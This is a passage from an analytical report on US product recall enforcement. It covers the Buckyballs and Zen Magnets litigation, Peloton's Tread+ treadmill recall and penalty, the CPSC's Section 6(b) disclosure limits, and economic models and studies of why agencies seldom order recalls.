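*Statement of Commissioner Marietta S. Robinson on the Order* (Robinson, 2014) argued for accepting the settlement. The CPSC had obtained the recall, end to sales, and publicity it had asked for. Robinson, who had joined the Commission in July 2013, could not see the opening offers or the lawyers' views of each side's weak points, because a Commissioner might later have to judge the case. So she compared the settlement with the original complaint, as she had done in private practice. This comparison shows whether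 the agency got the kind of remedy it wanted, but not whether the remedy was large enough to matter, which was Adler's objection.

Ann Marie Buerkle, the other Commissioner in favour, called it "troubling" that staff had added Zucker without a vote. Nord and Northup, who had left the Commission by then, said they would not have authorised it.

For Zucker, the settlement ended a case that could have left him with a recall bill of up to $57 million. He had already spent more than $375,000 on lawyers, according to Mintz's *CPSC Settles Complaint Against Ex-CEO of Buckyballs and Buckycubes* (2014). His settlement payment was not a fine, and he continued to dispute that the magnets were hazardous. In his press release, quoted by the legal blog Overlawyered, he stressed that he was paying less than 1 per cent of the estimated recall cost.

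The CPSC had less to gain from a trial than in 2012. Shops no longer sold Buckyballs, and six chains had already recalled theirs. After the settlement it became illegal for anyone to sell them, even second-hand on eBay or Craigslist, because federal law bars selling a product under a publicly announced recall, including a voluntary one. Silverman read the small sum, $375,000, as a sign that the agency doubted its case against Zucker. Adler suggested it may have been about as much as Zucker could pay. The public record doesn't show which mattered more.

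Both sides also avoided a ruling on the Park doctrine. Adler thought the Commission could name individuals in an appropriate case but had not decided whether this was one. Benson (2014) pointed out in *Does the Consumer Protection Safety Commission (CPSC) Have the Authority to Sue* that the question was still open after the settlement.

The CPSC (2014) announced the settlement as a voluntary recall, nearly two years after suing to force a recall. Refund claims closed on 17 January 2015. Shortly before then, the agency told Gizmodo that there had been a "modest" number of claims but gave no total for the refunds, so the settlement may have cost Zucker well under $375,000.

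### What happened to the company that kept fighting

Shihan Qu started Zen Magnets from his home in Boulder in 2009. By the time the CPSC finished its safety standard in October 2014, Zen was the only company still selling these magnets in the United States. Star Networks had also settled that year. Zen may have been harder to pressure than Maxfield because it sold through its own websites and 19 Colorado shops, so the CPSC could not shut down its sales by persuading a few national chains to drop the magnets.

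Zen partly won its trial. Metry, the judge who had allowed the case against Zucker, ruled that the magnets were not a substantial product hazard if sold with proper warnings and age recommendations. He ordered Zen to recall only those it had sold without them, and it could keep selling the rest. Maxfield had also put strong warnings on its sets from 2010, so the CPSC might well have lost much of the Buckyballs case before the same judge. Nobody could have known this in 2014, but it suggests that the agency gave up less by settling than Adler feared.

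Complaint Counsel appealed, and in June 2017 the Commissioners heard their first appeal of this kind in two decades, according to Crowell & Moring's *CPSC Hears Rare Oral Argument in Zen Magnets Recall Litigation* (2017). Four of the five had already voted for the safety standard on magnets. Zen asked three of them, Adler, Robinson and Elliot Kaye, to step aside because they had spoken publicly about the magnets' danger, but they refused.

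The Commissioners then overturned Metry's decision. They accepted that swallowing a magnet is misuse, but held that a product can be defective because of misuse that its maker could foresee. They found that warnings could not fix this defect because the danger came from the magnets themselves, which were small, loose and strong. They ordered Zen to stop selling the magnets and recall them all.

Zen sued, and the CPSC agreed to suspend part of its order while the case was pending. In June 2018 the district judge, Brooke Jackson, accepted the Commissioners' reasoning, noting that the agency's regulation lists the foreseeability of misuse as a factor in deciding whether a product has a defect. But he found that Adler's public remarks showed bias, so he sent the case back for a new appeal before an impartial panel. Mintz (2018) described the ruling as favourable precedent for the CPSC's recall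 powers even though the agency had lost.

Both sides appealed. In August 2020 three judges of the Tenth Circuit found no bias. Judge Bacharach wrote that officials may make a general rule and also decide a case on the same subject, unless they can no longer judge the case fairly. It counted in Adler's favour that he had made his remarks while the Commission was voting on the rule. Zen's lawyers asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in their *Petition for Rehearing En Banc of Zen Magnets, LLC* (Japha and House, 2020) that a biased remark is biased wherever an official makes it. The appeal judges did not decide whether the magnets were defective, so the CPSC's precedent on foreseeable misuse is only a district court ruling.

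The order to stop sales took effect on 21 December 2020, and Zen closed. In August 2021 the agency announced the recall of about 10 million magnets, and this time called it mandatory (CPSC, *Zen Magnets and Neoballs Magnets Recalled Due to Ingestion Hazard*, 2021). That is enough magnets for about 46,000 sets of 216, far fewer than the 2.5 million sets that Maxfield had sold.

Qu lost his business and spent much of his profit on lawyers, according to Westword's *Zen Magnets Calls It Quits After New Ruling in Eight-Year Fight*. He also lost a separate case. In July 2014 he bought 917,000 magnets at a discount from Star Networks, which was about to agree to a recall, Courthouse News reported. A federal judge barred him from selling them once they were under recall and ordered him to notify customers, offer refunds and destroy the stock. Qu said he incinerated more than 400,000 magnets to comply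 with a court order. The judge set a penalty of $5.5 million but cut it to about $10,000 because of the company's finances, according to Print & Promo Marketing.

Because Zen refused a recall, the CPSC spent nine years in litigation to recall one small company's magnets. Zen also persuaded the Tenth Circuit to strike down the safety standard in November 2016, since the agency had not properly explained the facts behind it. Other sellers then entered the market, and Westword reported a significant rise in children swallowing magnets after the ruling. Qu blamed newcomers who sold the magnets as toys. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the CPSC also had trouble with other sellers, and Adler compared the work to "whack-a-mole" when the agency announced Zen's recall. A Section 15 order binds only the companies in the case, so the agency also needed a general rule. It wrote a new one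 with better evidence, which the Tenth Circuit upheld in 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

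## What made Peloton recall its treadmill?

Zen Magnets fought the CPSC for nine years before its recall. Peloton, a New York company that sells internet-connected exercise bikes and treadmills, resisted for only 18 days after the agency warned the public about its Tread+ treadmill in April 2021. It had told customers it had no intention of recalling the machine, but on 5 May it recalled all of the roughly 125,000 it had sold. The CPSC did not order the recall and apparently never filed a complaint asking for an order.

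### From the first reports to the recall

Peloton launched the treadmill in 2018. Many treadmills have a thin, continuous belt, but this one had a belt of rubberised slats that ran on a rail. A CPSC spokesperson told Consumer Reports that the belt and the machine's height off the floor might make it particularly dangerous. The rear of the treadmill could pull children, pets and exercise balls underneath.

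Peloton began receiving reports of this in December 2018. The company started moving a warning label to the rear of the machine and looked into adding a guard there, but did not tell the CPSC, according to the agency's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), which settled a later penalty case. Companies must report immediately, which means within 24 hours, though a company that is unsure can normally take up to ten working days to investigate, according to the law firm Wiley's *Peloton Recall Highlights Rise in Consumer Product Injuries During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021).

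On 3 March 2021 Peloton learned that a six-year-old had died after becoming trapped under the rear of a Tread+. It reported the death to the CPSC the next day. By then it had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects caught under the machine, including 13 injuries besides the death. A CPSC commissioner later argued, in a statement on the agency's website, that the child might still be alive if Peloton had reported on time. That is plausible, but it assumes the agency would have issued a warning or recall quickly, which it struggles to do when a company resists.

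John Foley, Peloton's chief executive, made the death public on 18 March. The company then withheld contact details for some customers who had reported incidents, saying they had asked for privacy, and the CPSC had to issue a subpoena. Peloton had asked for the subpoena and complied with it, according to a Washington Post report cited in Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021). The subpoena let the company hand over the details without breaking its word to customers, but it also delayed the investigators. Axios' *Why Peloton's value has plummeted* (2021) pointed out that Peloton's website had meanwhile let anybody look up users' age, city and weight.

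The agency was also under pressure from Congress. On 13 April Schakowsky (2021), a House Democrat, wrote to the CPSC's acting chairman, Robert Adler, to complain that the agency had told the public little since announcing an investigation more than three weeks earlier.

CPSC staff asked Peloton to stop selling the Tread+ and recall it, and the company refused. On Saturday 17 April the agency issued a unilateral warning, citing 39 incidents, including the death, and urging people with children at home to stop using the treadmill at once. It also released a video of a child being dragged under the machine. At least one incident seemed to have happened while a parent was running, so locking the treadmill between workouts would not have prevented it.

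Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said the treadmill was safe if owners followed the instructions and kept children, pets and objects away. Foley wrote to customers that the company had "no intention" of recalling it or ending sales (Wahba, *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up*, 2021). Maxfield and Oberton had defended Buckyballs in much the same way. The CPSC's spokesperson told Consumer Reports that it was unrealistic to expect families to keep children away from the machine, since many have no separate room for it.

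Two and a half weeks later Foley apologised, saying in a joint announcement with the CPSC (2021) that Peloton had "made a mistake" in its first response to the recall request. That morning the Commissioners had voted to accept an agreement that followed, in Adler's words, "weeks of intense negotiation". Peloton stopped selling the Tread+ and offered owners a full refund until 6 November 2022. For owners who wanted to keep it, Peloton would move the treadmill for free to a room that children and pets could not enter. The company also promised software that would lock the treadmill after each use and require a four-digit passcode.

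On the same day, Peloton recalled a cheaper model, the Tread, because its touchscreen could fall off. Peloton had sold only about 1,050 of them in the United States.

CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021) lists 72 reports of people, pets or objects pulled under the Tread+, including 29 injuries to children. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the settlement's count of more than 150 reports and 13 injuries by early March, though the two documents may count different kinds of incident. Either way, when the CPSC cited 39 incidents in its warning, Peloton had already received several times as many reports.

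### Section 6(b) and the public-health finding

The CPSC published its warning 44 days after Peloton's report. The agency spent some of that time investigating the incidents and obtaining the subpoenaed details, but it also faced a legal obstacle that the FDA does not. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts what the CPSC may publish about a named company's product. The agency must normally give the manufacturer 15 days' notice of the information it plans to release and a chance to comment. A further five-day notice period can also apply.

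Congress cut the notice period from 30 days to 15 in 2008, according to a 2023 CPSC notice. The 2023 notice also cites a 1980 decision in which the Supreme Court applied the same restrictions to documents that the agency releases under the Freedom of Information Act. A separate provision limits what the agency can disclose from a company's own hazard report.

In *Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler on the Recall* (2021), Adler called Section 6(b) a "gag order". He wrote that the agency often had to negotiate for weeks before it could issue any safety warning, and that no other federal health and safety agency worked under such a rule. In the kratom case, by contrast, the FDA publicly named Triangle a week before it sent the company a notification of opportunity to initiate a recall.

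The section gives companies some control over the wording of a warning, because a dispute can delay its release. Officials who want to warn parents this week may accept a milder text to avoid a dispute that could last a month. Peloton said it would have agreed to a joint release if the agency had let it correct what it considered inaccuracies. Consumer advocates often describe the section as giving companies a veto. The Los Angeles Times column *Peloton won't recall treadmill that killed a child. Why aren't officials acting?* (2021) stated that the CPSC could not issue a warning without the company's permission. That overstates the company's power, because the agency had just issued a warning over Peloton's objections.

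The same column described a much worse delay. Fisher-Price sold nearly 5 million Rock 'n Play sleepers, in which babies could turn over and suffocate. More than 30 deaths were associated with the product before the company recalled it in April 2019, about a decade after it went on sale. William Wallace, who managed safety policy at Consumer Reports, said the company and the CPSC knew babies were dying while parents did not, and blamed Section 6(b).

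With Peloton, the CPSC used an exception that lets it shorten or waive the notice periods if the Commission finds that public health and safety requires it. Since 2008 the agency has not had to publish this finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An opinion article in Product Safety Letter argued that the finding could appear in the warning itself, and in the Peloton warning it took up one sentence. The CPSC still had to include the company's comments, so the warning ended with Peloton's claim that it was inaccurate and misleading.

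During the dispute, Schakowsky, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Bobby Rush introduced bills to repeal Section 6(b). According to the Los Angeles Times column, all previous attempts had failed, and manufacturers would probably oppose these bills too.

### What the warning cost Peloton

The warning did not legally require Peloton to recall the treadmill or stop selling it. The agency's staff had asked shops to stop selling Buckyballs, but they could not do the same with the Tread+ because Peloton sold it only through its own showrooms and website. The pressure had to come from other people who read the warning.

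Consumer Reports was among the first to act on the CPSC's warning. The Tread+ was its highest-rated treadmill, with a top score for user safety, but its tests did not check whether a machine could pull things underneath. On 21 April it removed the treadmill from its ratings and stopped recommending it, which it called a "rare and unusual step". It had no new test results and relied on the incident data that the CPSC had described, so the agency's warning was enough to end an independent endorsement of the treadmill within four days.

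Investors also reacted to the warning, and Peloton's shares fell by about 10 per cent on Monday 19 April, the next trading day. Bank of America lowered its target price for the stock and said the dispute could slow growth in subscribers. Front Office Sports reported that the shares fell 22 per cent between early April and 4 May. But Axios attributed most of the company's decline since January to the economy reopening after the pandemic, which left people less willing to spend thousands of dollars on exercising at home.

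The share price is weaker evidence for why Peloton gave in than it first appears, because the shares fell even further when it did. Fox Business' *Peloton's treadmill recall erases $4B in value* (2021) reports that they lost 14.5 per cent on the day of the recall, cutting the company's value by about $4 billion to $24.3 billion. If Foley's only aim had been to protect the share price that week, he would have had little reason to announce a recall. The next day Peloton estimated that the recall would reduce sales by about $165 million that quarter, and the shares rose by about 4 per cent in late trading. Gurman's *Peloton reveals the cost of its treadmill recall* (2021) reports that investors had feared worse.

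In the worst case, refunding all 125,000 machines at full price would have cost Peloton about $537 million, roughly 13 per cent of its sales in the year to June 2021, which SGI Europe put at $4,021.8 million. Offering to move or lock the treadmill gave owners a reason to keep it, which probably saved the company a good deal of money.

An investor sued Peloton on 29 April, before the recall, and a second sued on 24 May. In a combined case, investors alleged that Peloton and some of its officers had misled shareholders about the safety of the Tread+. Peloton agreed to settle for $13.95 million, and a court approved the settlement in July 2024, according to Peloton's *Form 8-K* (2025). Other shareholders sued the company's directors and officers on its behalf and later settled in return for changes to its governance. Peloton denied wrongdoing throughout. In April 2021, the larger legal risk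 probably came from future injuries. If another child had died, Peloton would have had difficulty defending itself because it had told parents to keep using the treadmill after a federal warning.

### Why Peloton gave way

Peloton could afford to lose the Tread+. The investment firm Cowen expected it to make up about 2.2 per cent of the roughly 1.6 million bikes and treadmills Peloton would sell in 2021, according to Quartz, and bikes accounted for more than 90 per cent of the company's hardware sales. Unlike Maxfield and Oberton, which sold only magnets, Peloton was risking a large business to protect a small product. It had 2.08 million subscriptions to classes on its equipment, and 98 per cent of subscribers were on monthly terms and could easily leave.

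Peloton also had something to gain from a deal. It had planned to expand US sales of the cheaper Tread on 27 May, and Cowen considered a delay to that launch "more concerning" than the loss of the Tread+. Foley said regulators would have to approve the hardware changes Peloton was working on. To stay in the treadmill business, the company needed the CPSC's cooperation, which it was unlikely to get while calling the agency's warnings misleading.

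The threat of a mandatory recall order probably mattered much less. Zen Magnets had still not begun its recall in April 2021, and Peloton's lawyers could have told the company that a Section 15 case might take years. Wallace called the agency's recall power "functionally unusable". A Section 12 suit would have been faster in theory, but the CPSC had not brought one for decades. The penalty settlement mentions no complaint between the warning and the joint recall.

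The CPSC may still have privately threatened to file a complaint. It negotiated with Peloton for weeks, and neither has published what they said. A complaint would also have hurt Peloton long before a judge ruled, by keeping the child's death in the news and giving the agency more chances to present its evidence. But most of that damage would have come from publicity, which the CPSC had already shown it could create on its own. On the public evidence, the warning made it harmful for Peloton to refuse a recall, and the company's plans for its other treadmills gave it a reason to settle quickly.

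### The penalty for reporting late

The recall left open why Peloton had waited so long to report. In September 2022 Claims Journal reported that the company disagreed with CPSC staff and was in confidential talks with the agency, and that the Department of Justice was among several agencies investigating it. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of $19.065 million, which the Commissioners accepted 4–0, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). Peloton did not admit a violation.

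Late reporting accounted for $16.025 million of the total, the largest penalty the law allowed for the period, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC’s Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023). The whole penalty was only about 0.5 per cent of Peloton's sales in the year of the recall, or less than two days' revenue. At list price, the Tread+ machines that Peloton sold between 2018 and 2021 brought in about $537 million, more than 30 times the penalty for reporting late. Because that penalty was already at the legal maximum, it could not have been higher if Peloton had waited another year to report.

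The other $3.04 million was for 38 treadmills that Peloton's staff and outside delivery firms took to customers between the recall in May 2021 and that August, despite the ban on distributing recalled products. That is $80,000 per machine, nearly 19 times its price and far more than Peloton paid per treadmill for delaying the recall. Peloton said it had asked its delivery partners to pause before the announcement and had reported the 38 deliveries itself. Commissioner Peter Feldman thought the company had lost control of its distribution during the pandemic.

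The settlement also requires Peloton to run a compliance programme and send the CPSC sworn reports on it every year for five years.

Fear of a penalty may have influenced Peloton in April 2021, but it was probably not the main reason for the recall. The CPSC had imposed only four civil fines since the start of 2018. Peloton had also reported late, and recalling the treadmill could not change that. It may have hoped that cooperating would reduce its penalty, but it paid the maximum for late reporting. The threat of a fine matters more earlier, when a company is deciding whether to tell the CPSC about a hazard. It did not work on Peloton, which kept reports of the hazard to itself for more than two years.

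The government still brings such cases. On 22 December 2025 the Department of Justice, working with the CPSC, sued the toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker for allegedly failing to report potential hazards in time. It was the first product safety case from a branch created in a reorganisation of the department that September, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Brings First CPSA Case Under New Enforcement Branch*. The complaint alleges no crime, but the reorganisation also created a unit for criminal investigations into safety-related harms, and the law firm advised companies to consider their criminal exposure when deciding whether to report. Executives who could treat a capped fine as a business cost might find the possibility of prosecution harder to ignore.

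## Why do the agencies so seldom use their power to compel?

Agencies seldom order recalls mainly because companies usually agree to them first. A company will usually agree if it expects to lose more by refusing, and an agreement saves the agency the expense of a hearing or a lawsuit. This explanation fits the FDA's food cases well but the CPSC's cases less well. The CPSC took eight years to stop Zen Magnets from selling its product, and companies in dispute with the agency seem to worry more about losing customers and retailers than about an order that may come years later.

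### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

Most divorcing couples settle property and custody without asking a judge to decide. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, argued that the law still affects these couples because it provides the framework for their negotiations. A spouse who knows roughly what a court would award has no reason to accept much less.

A company deciding how to answer a recall request is in a similar position. It compares the recall the agency wants with what it expects to happen if it refuses. If officials could get an order quickly, the company gains little by refusing, and the two sides may agree without anyone mentioning an order. An agency's power to compel can therefore work very well even if it issues few orders.

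In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended that regulators begin with persuasion and move to harsher sanctions only when a company fails to cooperate. The FDA's food recall procedure follows this pattern. Kasel and USPlabs agreed to recalls after a notification of opportunity, while Triangle held out until the FDA issued an order. The CPSC can publish a warning, which binds nobody, or start a case that may last for years, but it has little in between except asking a court to halt sales temporarily.

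Ayres and Braithwaite called an agency that speaks softly while holding a severe sanction a "benign big gun". Braithwaite later reported that among Australian business regulators, such agencies rarely or never punished anyone, while agencies with weaker powers prosecuted much more often, as the bargaining explanation predicts. But the comparison doesn't prove that severe powers caused the restraint, since agencies with such powers may also deal with a few large companies that they see constantly and would rather not take to court.

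Daniels (2012) goes further in *When Agencies Go Nuclear*, arguing that an agency can rely heavily on a power it almost never exercises. He focuses on "regulatory nukes", powers that would devastate the target and are politically impossible to use except in extreme cases. His opening example is Yale Law School, which barred military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress allowed the Department of Defense to cut off federal funding to a whole university if any part of it kept recruiters out. Yale was receiving about $300 million a year, little of which went to the law school. The law school challenged the threat in court, lost, and admitted the recruiters in 2007.

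A food recall order is a much less drastic measure. The FDA ordered Triangle to stop distribution one day after sending its letter and faced no great political row over it. The CPSC's power to sue over an imminent hazard is closer to what Daniels describes, because the agency left it unused from 1987 until July 2026. A threat works only if the company believes the agency would carry it out, and after decades without a case, companies had good reason to doubt that the CPSC would sue.

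Daniels borrows from Thomas Schelling, the economist who used game theory to explain how countries bargain with nuclear weapons. He lists several ways to make a threat credible, including staking one's reputation and showing a willingness to take intermediate steps. The FDA's notification of opportunity does some of both. It is a formal step with a deadline, and if the agency let the deadline pass without acting, companies would take its next letter less seriously.

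### A worked example

Economists have put the same reasoning into formal models. Segerson and Miceli (1998), for instance, studied voluntary environmental agreements that companies make under the threat of legislation. For recalls, a simple version says that a company will agree if a voluntary recall costs no more than refusing, and that the cost of refusing is:

*p* × (cost of an ordered recall) + legal costs + bad publicity − profit earned while the case runs

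Here *p* is the probability, as the company sees it, that the agency will eventually get its order.

Suppose a voluntary recall would cost a company $10 million. An ordered recall would cost $14 million, perhaps because the agency would insist on full refunds. Fighting the case would cost $2 million in legal fees and $5 million in bad publicity, but the company would earn $6 million by selling the product in the meantime. If the company thinks the agency has an even chance of winning, it counts half the cost of an ordered recall, so its expected cost of refusing is $7 million + $2 million + $5 million − $6 million = $8 million. This is less than $10 million, so it refuses. The table shows how the decision changes with the circumstances.

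| Circumstances | Cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of an order | $8m | Refuse |
| 80% chance of an order | $12.2m | Recall |
| 50% chance, but an order stops sales at once | $14m | Recall |
| 80% chance, but no bad publicity | $7.2m | Refuse |
| Certain order, but a longer case lets the company earn $12m | $9m | Refuse |

In the basic case, the company is indifferent between agreeing to a recall and refusing when the chance of an order is about 64 per cent. If an order stops sales at the start, the company loses the $6 million of profit and will agree at any chance above about 21 per cent. With food, the FDA can order a company to stop distribution before a hearing. The CPSC normally cannot, so it needs a much stronger case to make the same company agree.

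Refusing a recall can be worthwhile even for a company that is sure to lose, if the case lasts long enough. The example slightly overstates the benefit of refusing, because legal costs also grow with time and each injury in the meantime can bring another lawsuit. Zen Magnets kept selling for more than eight years, but its owner spent much of the profit on lawyers.

Bad publicity and the threat of an order also reinforce each other. With an 80 per cent chance of an order, the company in the example still refuses if the dispute doesn't hurt its reputation. With the same bad publicity but no chance of an order, refusing costs only $1 million, and publicity would have to do $14 million of damage before the company agreed. Neither pressure is enough by itself with these numbers, but they could be quite different for a company with a famous brand.

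So far the voluntary recall has had a fixed cost of $10 million, but the two sides usually negotiate the cost too. The company that faces a 50 per cent chance of an order will refuse a $10 million recall but accept one that costs up to $8 million. The agency can get an agreement by accepting repairs instead of refunds, or a shorter period for claims. An $8 million recall now may well be worth more to the agency than an even chance of a $14 million recall in several years, especially if children could be hurt while the case runs. The Buckyballs settlement was an extreme case of such a discount.

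A low number of orders does not by itself show whether an agency is strong or weak. A strong agency will see few refusals because companies are afraid of it, but a weak agency may also see few if it asks for less. To tell the two apart, one would have to look at what the companies agreed to do.

The model also assumes that the company has a fair idea of its chances. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which drew on interviews with recently divorced men and women, hypothesized that the law's influence on negotiations depends on how people frame their claim, how lawyers take part and whom people turn to for information. Something similar probably holds for recalls. A large manufacturer has lawyers who have handled many recall requests, while the owner of a small supplement company may never have heard of Section 423 before the letter comes.

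### Could something else explain the lack of orders?

Formal procedures can be so slow that officials prefer whatever a company will agree to. In 2011 the FDA turned down a petition from the Environmental Defense Fund asking it to withdraw approval of antibiotics in livestock feed. According to Heinzerling (2013), the agency encouraged the feed industry to take voluntary measures because it believed the process for withdrawing approvals would take too long.

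The FDA once took much the same view of recalls. When Noah described its methods in *The Little Agency That Could* (2008), the agency could order recalls of only a few kinds of product. Government reports had recommended wider powers, but the agency had generally resisted them. Noah quotes a 1984 account by Eugene Pfeifer, which says officials feared that Congress would attach slow and burdensome procedures to any recall power. Companies generally complied with requests anyway, so the agency saw no reason to risk a working system. It now asks Congress for the power to order drug recalls, so it has evidently changed its mind.

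Slowness explains well why the CPSC seldom orders recalls, but it doesn't explain the FDA's record on food nearly as well. The FDA can order a food recall within days, as it did with Triangle, yet it has issued only one such order in the years for which it has published figures. If delay were the main obstacle, the agency would use its quickest power most often.

A shortage of staff is another plausible reason. Noah notes that the FDA oversees a quarter of all the consumer goods sold in the United States. He cites research by Mary Olson, who found that budget cuts and a growing number of product applications between 1972 and 1992 led the agency to monitor companies less and to use cheaper forms of enforcement. Court cases also take extra work, because the FDA has to bring them through the Department of Justice. By requesting a recall instead, FDA staff avoid having to persuade both that department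 and a judge. *Litigating Authority for the FDA* (2022) describes the agency's enforcement policy as the result of many separate decisions by individual officials, each open to negotiation.

But federal regulators as a group are not short of money. Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, points out that their budgets had doubled since 2000 and their staff had grown by more than 60 per cent. Those totals cover every regulatory agency, so they do not show how the FDA and CPSC fared. The FDA's use of notifications of opportunity is stronger evidence. It can send one without a lawsuit or another department's consent, yet it sent only three in its first eight years with the power. Lack of staff may help to explain why officials start with a phone call, but it cannot easily explain why they so rarely go on to send a notification.

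Some critics suspect that agencies are captured, meaning they serve the companies they regulate instead of the public. Noah mentions one channel for such influence at the FDA. Drug and device makers pay fees that help fund the agency, and Congress periodically leaves the agency and the industry to negotiate the terms of new fee legislation.

Other evidence suggests that companies fear the FDA more than they influence it. In a 1993 survey reported by Forbes, 84 per cent of respondents had not pressed possibly legitimate complaints against the agency because they feared retaliation. Members of Congress were still arguing over such claims two years later, and one of them, John Dingell, thought the accusations "decidedly premature". Companies also have an interest in portraying their regulator as a bully, so the figure deserves some caution. Still, a captured CPSC would hardly have sued the makers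 of desk magnets or published a video of a child trapped under a Peloton treadmill. Industry influence on recalls is easier to see in the law, such as Section 6(b), which restricts what the CPSC may publish about a company's product.

Perhaps companies recall products because they fear publicity, and the legal power to compel them hardly matters. Noah quotes the law professor Ernest Gellhorn, who wrote in 1973 that the threat of publicity was "usually the most potent persuader" available to the FDA. The agency had no general power to order food recalls then. The law allowed it to publicise a product only if there was imminent danger to health or gross deception of consumers, but companies could do little about a warning once it was out. Federal courts declined to block FDA publicity in 1957 and 1974. In 1977 the agency proposed a policy to limit its use of publicity, but never adopted it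 and withdrew the proposal in 1991.

Peloton's recall fits this explanation best, and the food cases fit it less well. Triangle refused to recall its kratom even after the FDA had publicly linked it to contaminated capsules. Kasel refused for months, then gave way within days of a letter that raised the possibility of an order. Haifa Smoked Fish and Darwin's Natural Pet Products held out even though the FDA was warning people about their products by name or was clearly prepared to. Publicity puts the least pressure on companies that have no valuable brand to protect or whose customers are unlikely to see the warning.

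Companies also recall products for which no agency can order a recall, including most drugs and all meat. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the power is unimportant, because an agency without it can still have other ways to hurt a company. Noah argues that drug companies agreed to recalls because they knew that refusing would invite seizures, court action or bad publicity. The FDA also used to tell government buyers to stop dealing with a company that had received a warning letter. Few manufacturers could afford to lose those sales, since the federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs. Meat inspectors have similar leverage because they can close a plant.

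These products show that an agency needs some credible way to harm a company that refuses a recall, and that a recall order is only one of several.

Companies also have their own reasons to recall a product. A recall can reduce injuries and the lawsuits that follow, and a manufacturer that acts early may keep its customers' trust. If these reasons were enough in most cases, most of these recalls would happen even without an agency.

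### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Researchers know little about how disputes with agencies end when they stay out of court. According to *Administrative Law as a Business Strategy* (2025), legal scholars usually study the cases that reach a judge and pay little attention to whether and how a dispute gets that far. Recall talks are even harder to study because they are mostly private, and companies have good reason to present a recall as their own decision.

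The competing explanations do make different predictions, though, and researchers could check them against recall data:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Companies fear an order | Recalls become faster or more generous after Congress gives an agency the power to order them |
| Procedure is too slow | Agencies use their quick powers often and their slow ones rarely |
| Staff are too few | Orders become more common when an agency's budget grows |
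| Agencies are captured | Influential companies receive fewer requests, or easier terms |
| Publicity is enough | Recalls follow news coverage, whether or not the agency could order one |
| Companies act in their own interest | Recall rates differ little between products with and without an effective regulator |

A 2011 law gave the FDA the power to order food recalls but no general power to order drug recalls. Researchers could compare food and drug recalls before and after the law to test whether that power affects what companies do voluntarily. They would have to allow for the law's other changes to food safety rules. They would also need to know how long each company took to agree and what it offered, since the number of recalls depends heavily on how many contaminated products inspectors happen to find.

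Cars are the best-studied case. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls, which either it or the manufacturer can start. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, examined recalls by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998 and found that manufacturers were more likely to start the inexpensive ones. The government tended to start larger and less hazardous recalls, and those involving older models and financially weak companies.

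This is roughly the pattern the worked example would produce. Cheap recalls are worth doing without any pressure. A very dangerous defect brings lawsuits and bad publicity, so the manufacturer has its own reasons to act quickly. That leaves the government with large, expensive recalls for lesser hazards, which companies are more willing to put off. A company that is short of money also gains more from delay.

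Rupp and Taylor's findings count somewhat against capture, since an agency that served the big carmakers would avoid imposing its largest recalls on them. But such an agency might also target weak companies, and the data show that pattern too. The study's main limit here is that it identifies who started a recall but not why. If a carmaker started a recall because it knew NHTSA was about to ask for one, the recall would count as the manufacturer's initiative even though the threat caused it.

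A structural model could deal with this problem. *Why Do Automakers Initiate Recalls?*, a 2019 working paper by Colak and Bray, treats car recalls as a game in which the carmaker and the regulator each act on what they expect the other to do. With such a model, researchers can use past decisions to estimate what each side loses by recalling a car or by waiting, then simulate what carmakers would do with no regulator. If they recall far fewer vehicles in the simulation, the threat was important, but if they recall nearly as many, most recalls were in the companies' own interest. The result depends on how accurate the researchers' initial assumptions about both sides' motives are.

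Testing the publicity explanation requires measuring news coverage separately from legal pressure. Astvansh, Wang and Shi (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, set out to do this for safety defects in the vehicles of 22 manufacturers between June 2009 and December 2020. Journalists often write about a defect because a regulator is investigating it, so it is hard to tell whether a company is reacting to the coverage or the investigation.

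The harm from publicity also varies with timing. *Hiding in the Herd* found that car recalls come in clusters, with one company's recall closely followed by others, and that the stock market penalises a company differently depending on its place in the cluster. Carmakers may therefore time a recall to suit investors as well as the regulator, and a company can partly control the $5 million for bad publicity in the worked example.

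All these studies start from defects that someone has already made public. Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang note in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* that US regulators caught Toyota and General Motors deliberately hiding defects to avoid massive recalls. While a company hides a defect, there is almost no chance of an order because the agency has nothing to act on. The US regulator publicly announces all its ongoing investigations, while its British counterpart follows a different policy. An announcement warns drivers early, but the bad publicity starts to hurt the carmaker before anyone has established that the car is defective.

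The evidence so far suggests that the threat of an order matters most where an agency can act fast, as the FDA can with food. Where orders are slow, publicity and pressure on retailers matter more. Many recalls, particularly cheap ones, would probably happen without any of these pressures.

### The rule-of-law objection

If agencies usually get their way by threat, companies can lose their business without anyone having proved that they did something wrong. Noah calls this practice "administrative arm-twisting". An agency threatens to penalise a company or withhold something it needs, hoping the company will "voluntarily" do what the agency wants. He accepts that such threats are often just a more efficient way to reach a goal that Congress has authorised, but he objects that the FDA has also used them to get things it had no power to require.

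One of his examples is Syntex, the maker of the painkiller Naprosyn. In 1991 it agreed to run corrective advertisements and to submit all its promotional material to the FDA in advance for two years, though federal law generally prohibits the agency from requiring such approval. According to the trade press, the FDA had threatened to seize the company's entire stock of the drug.

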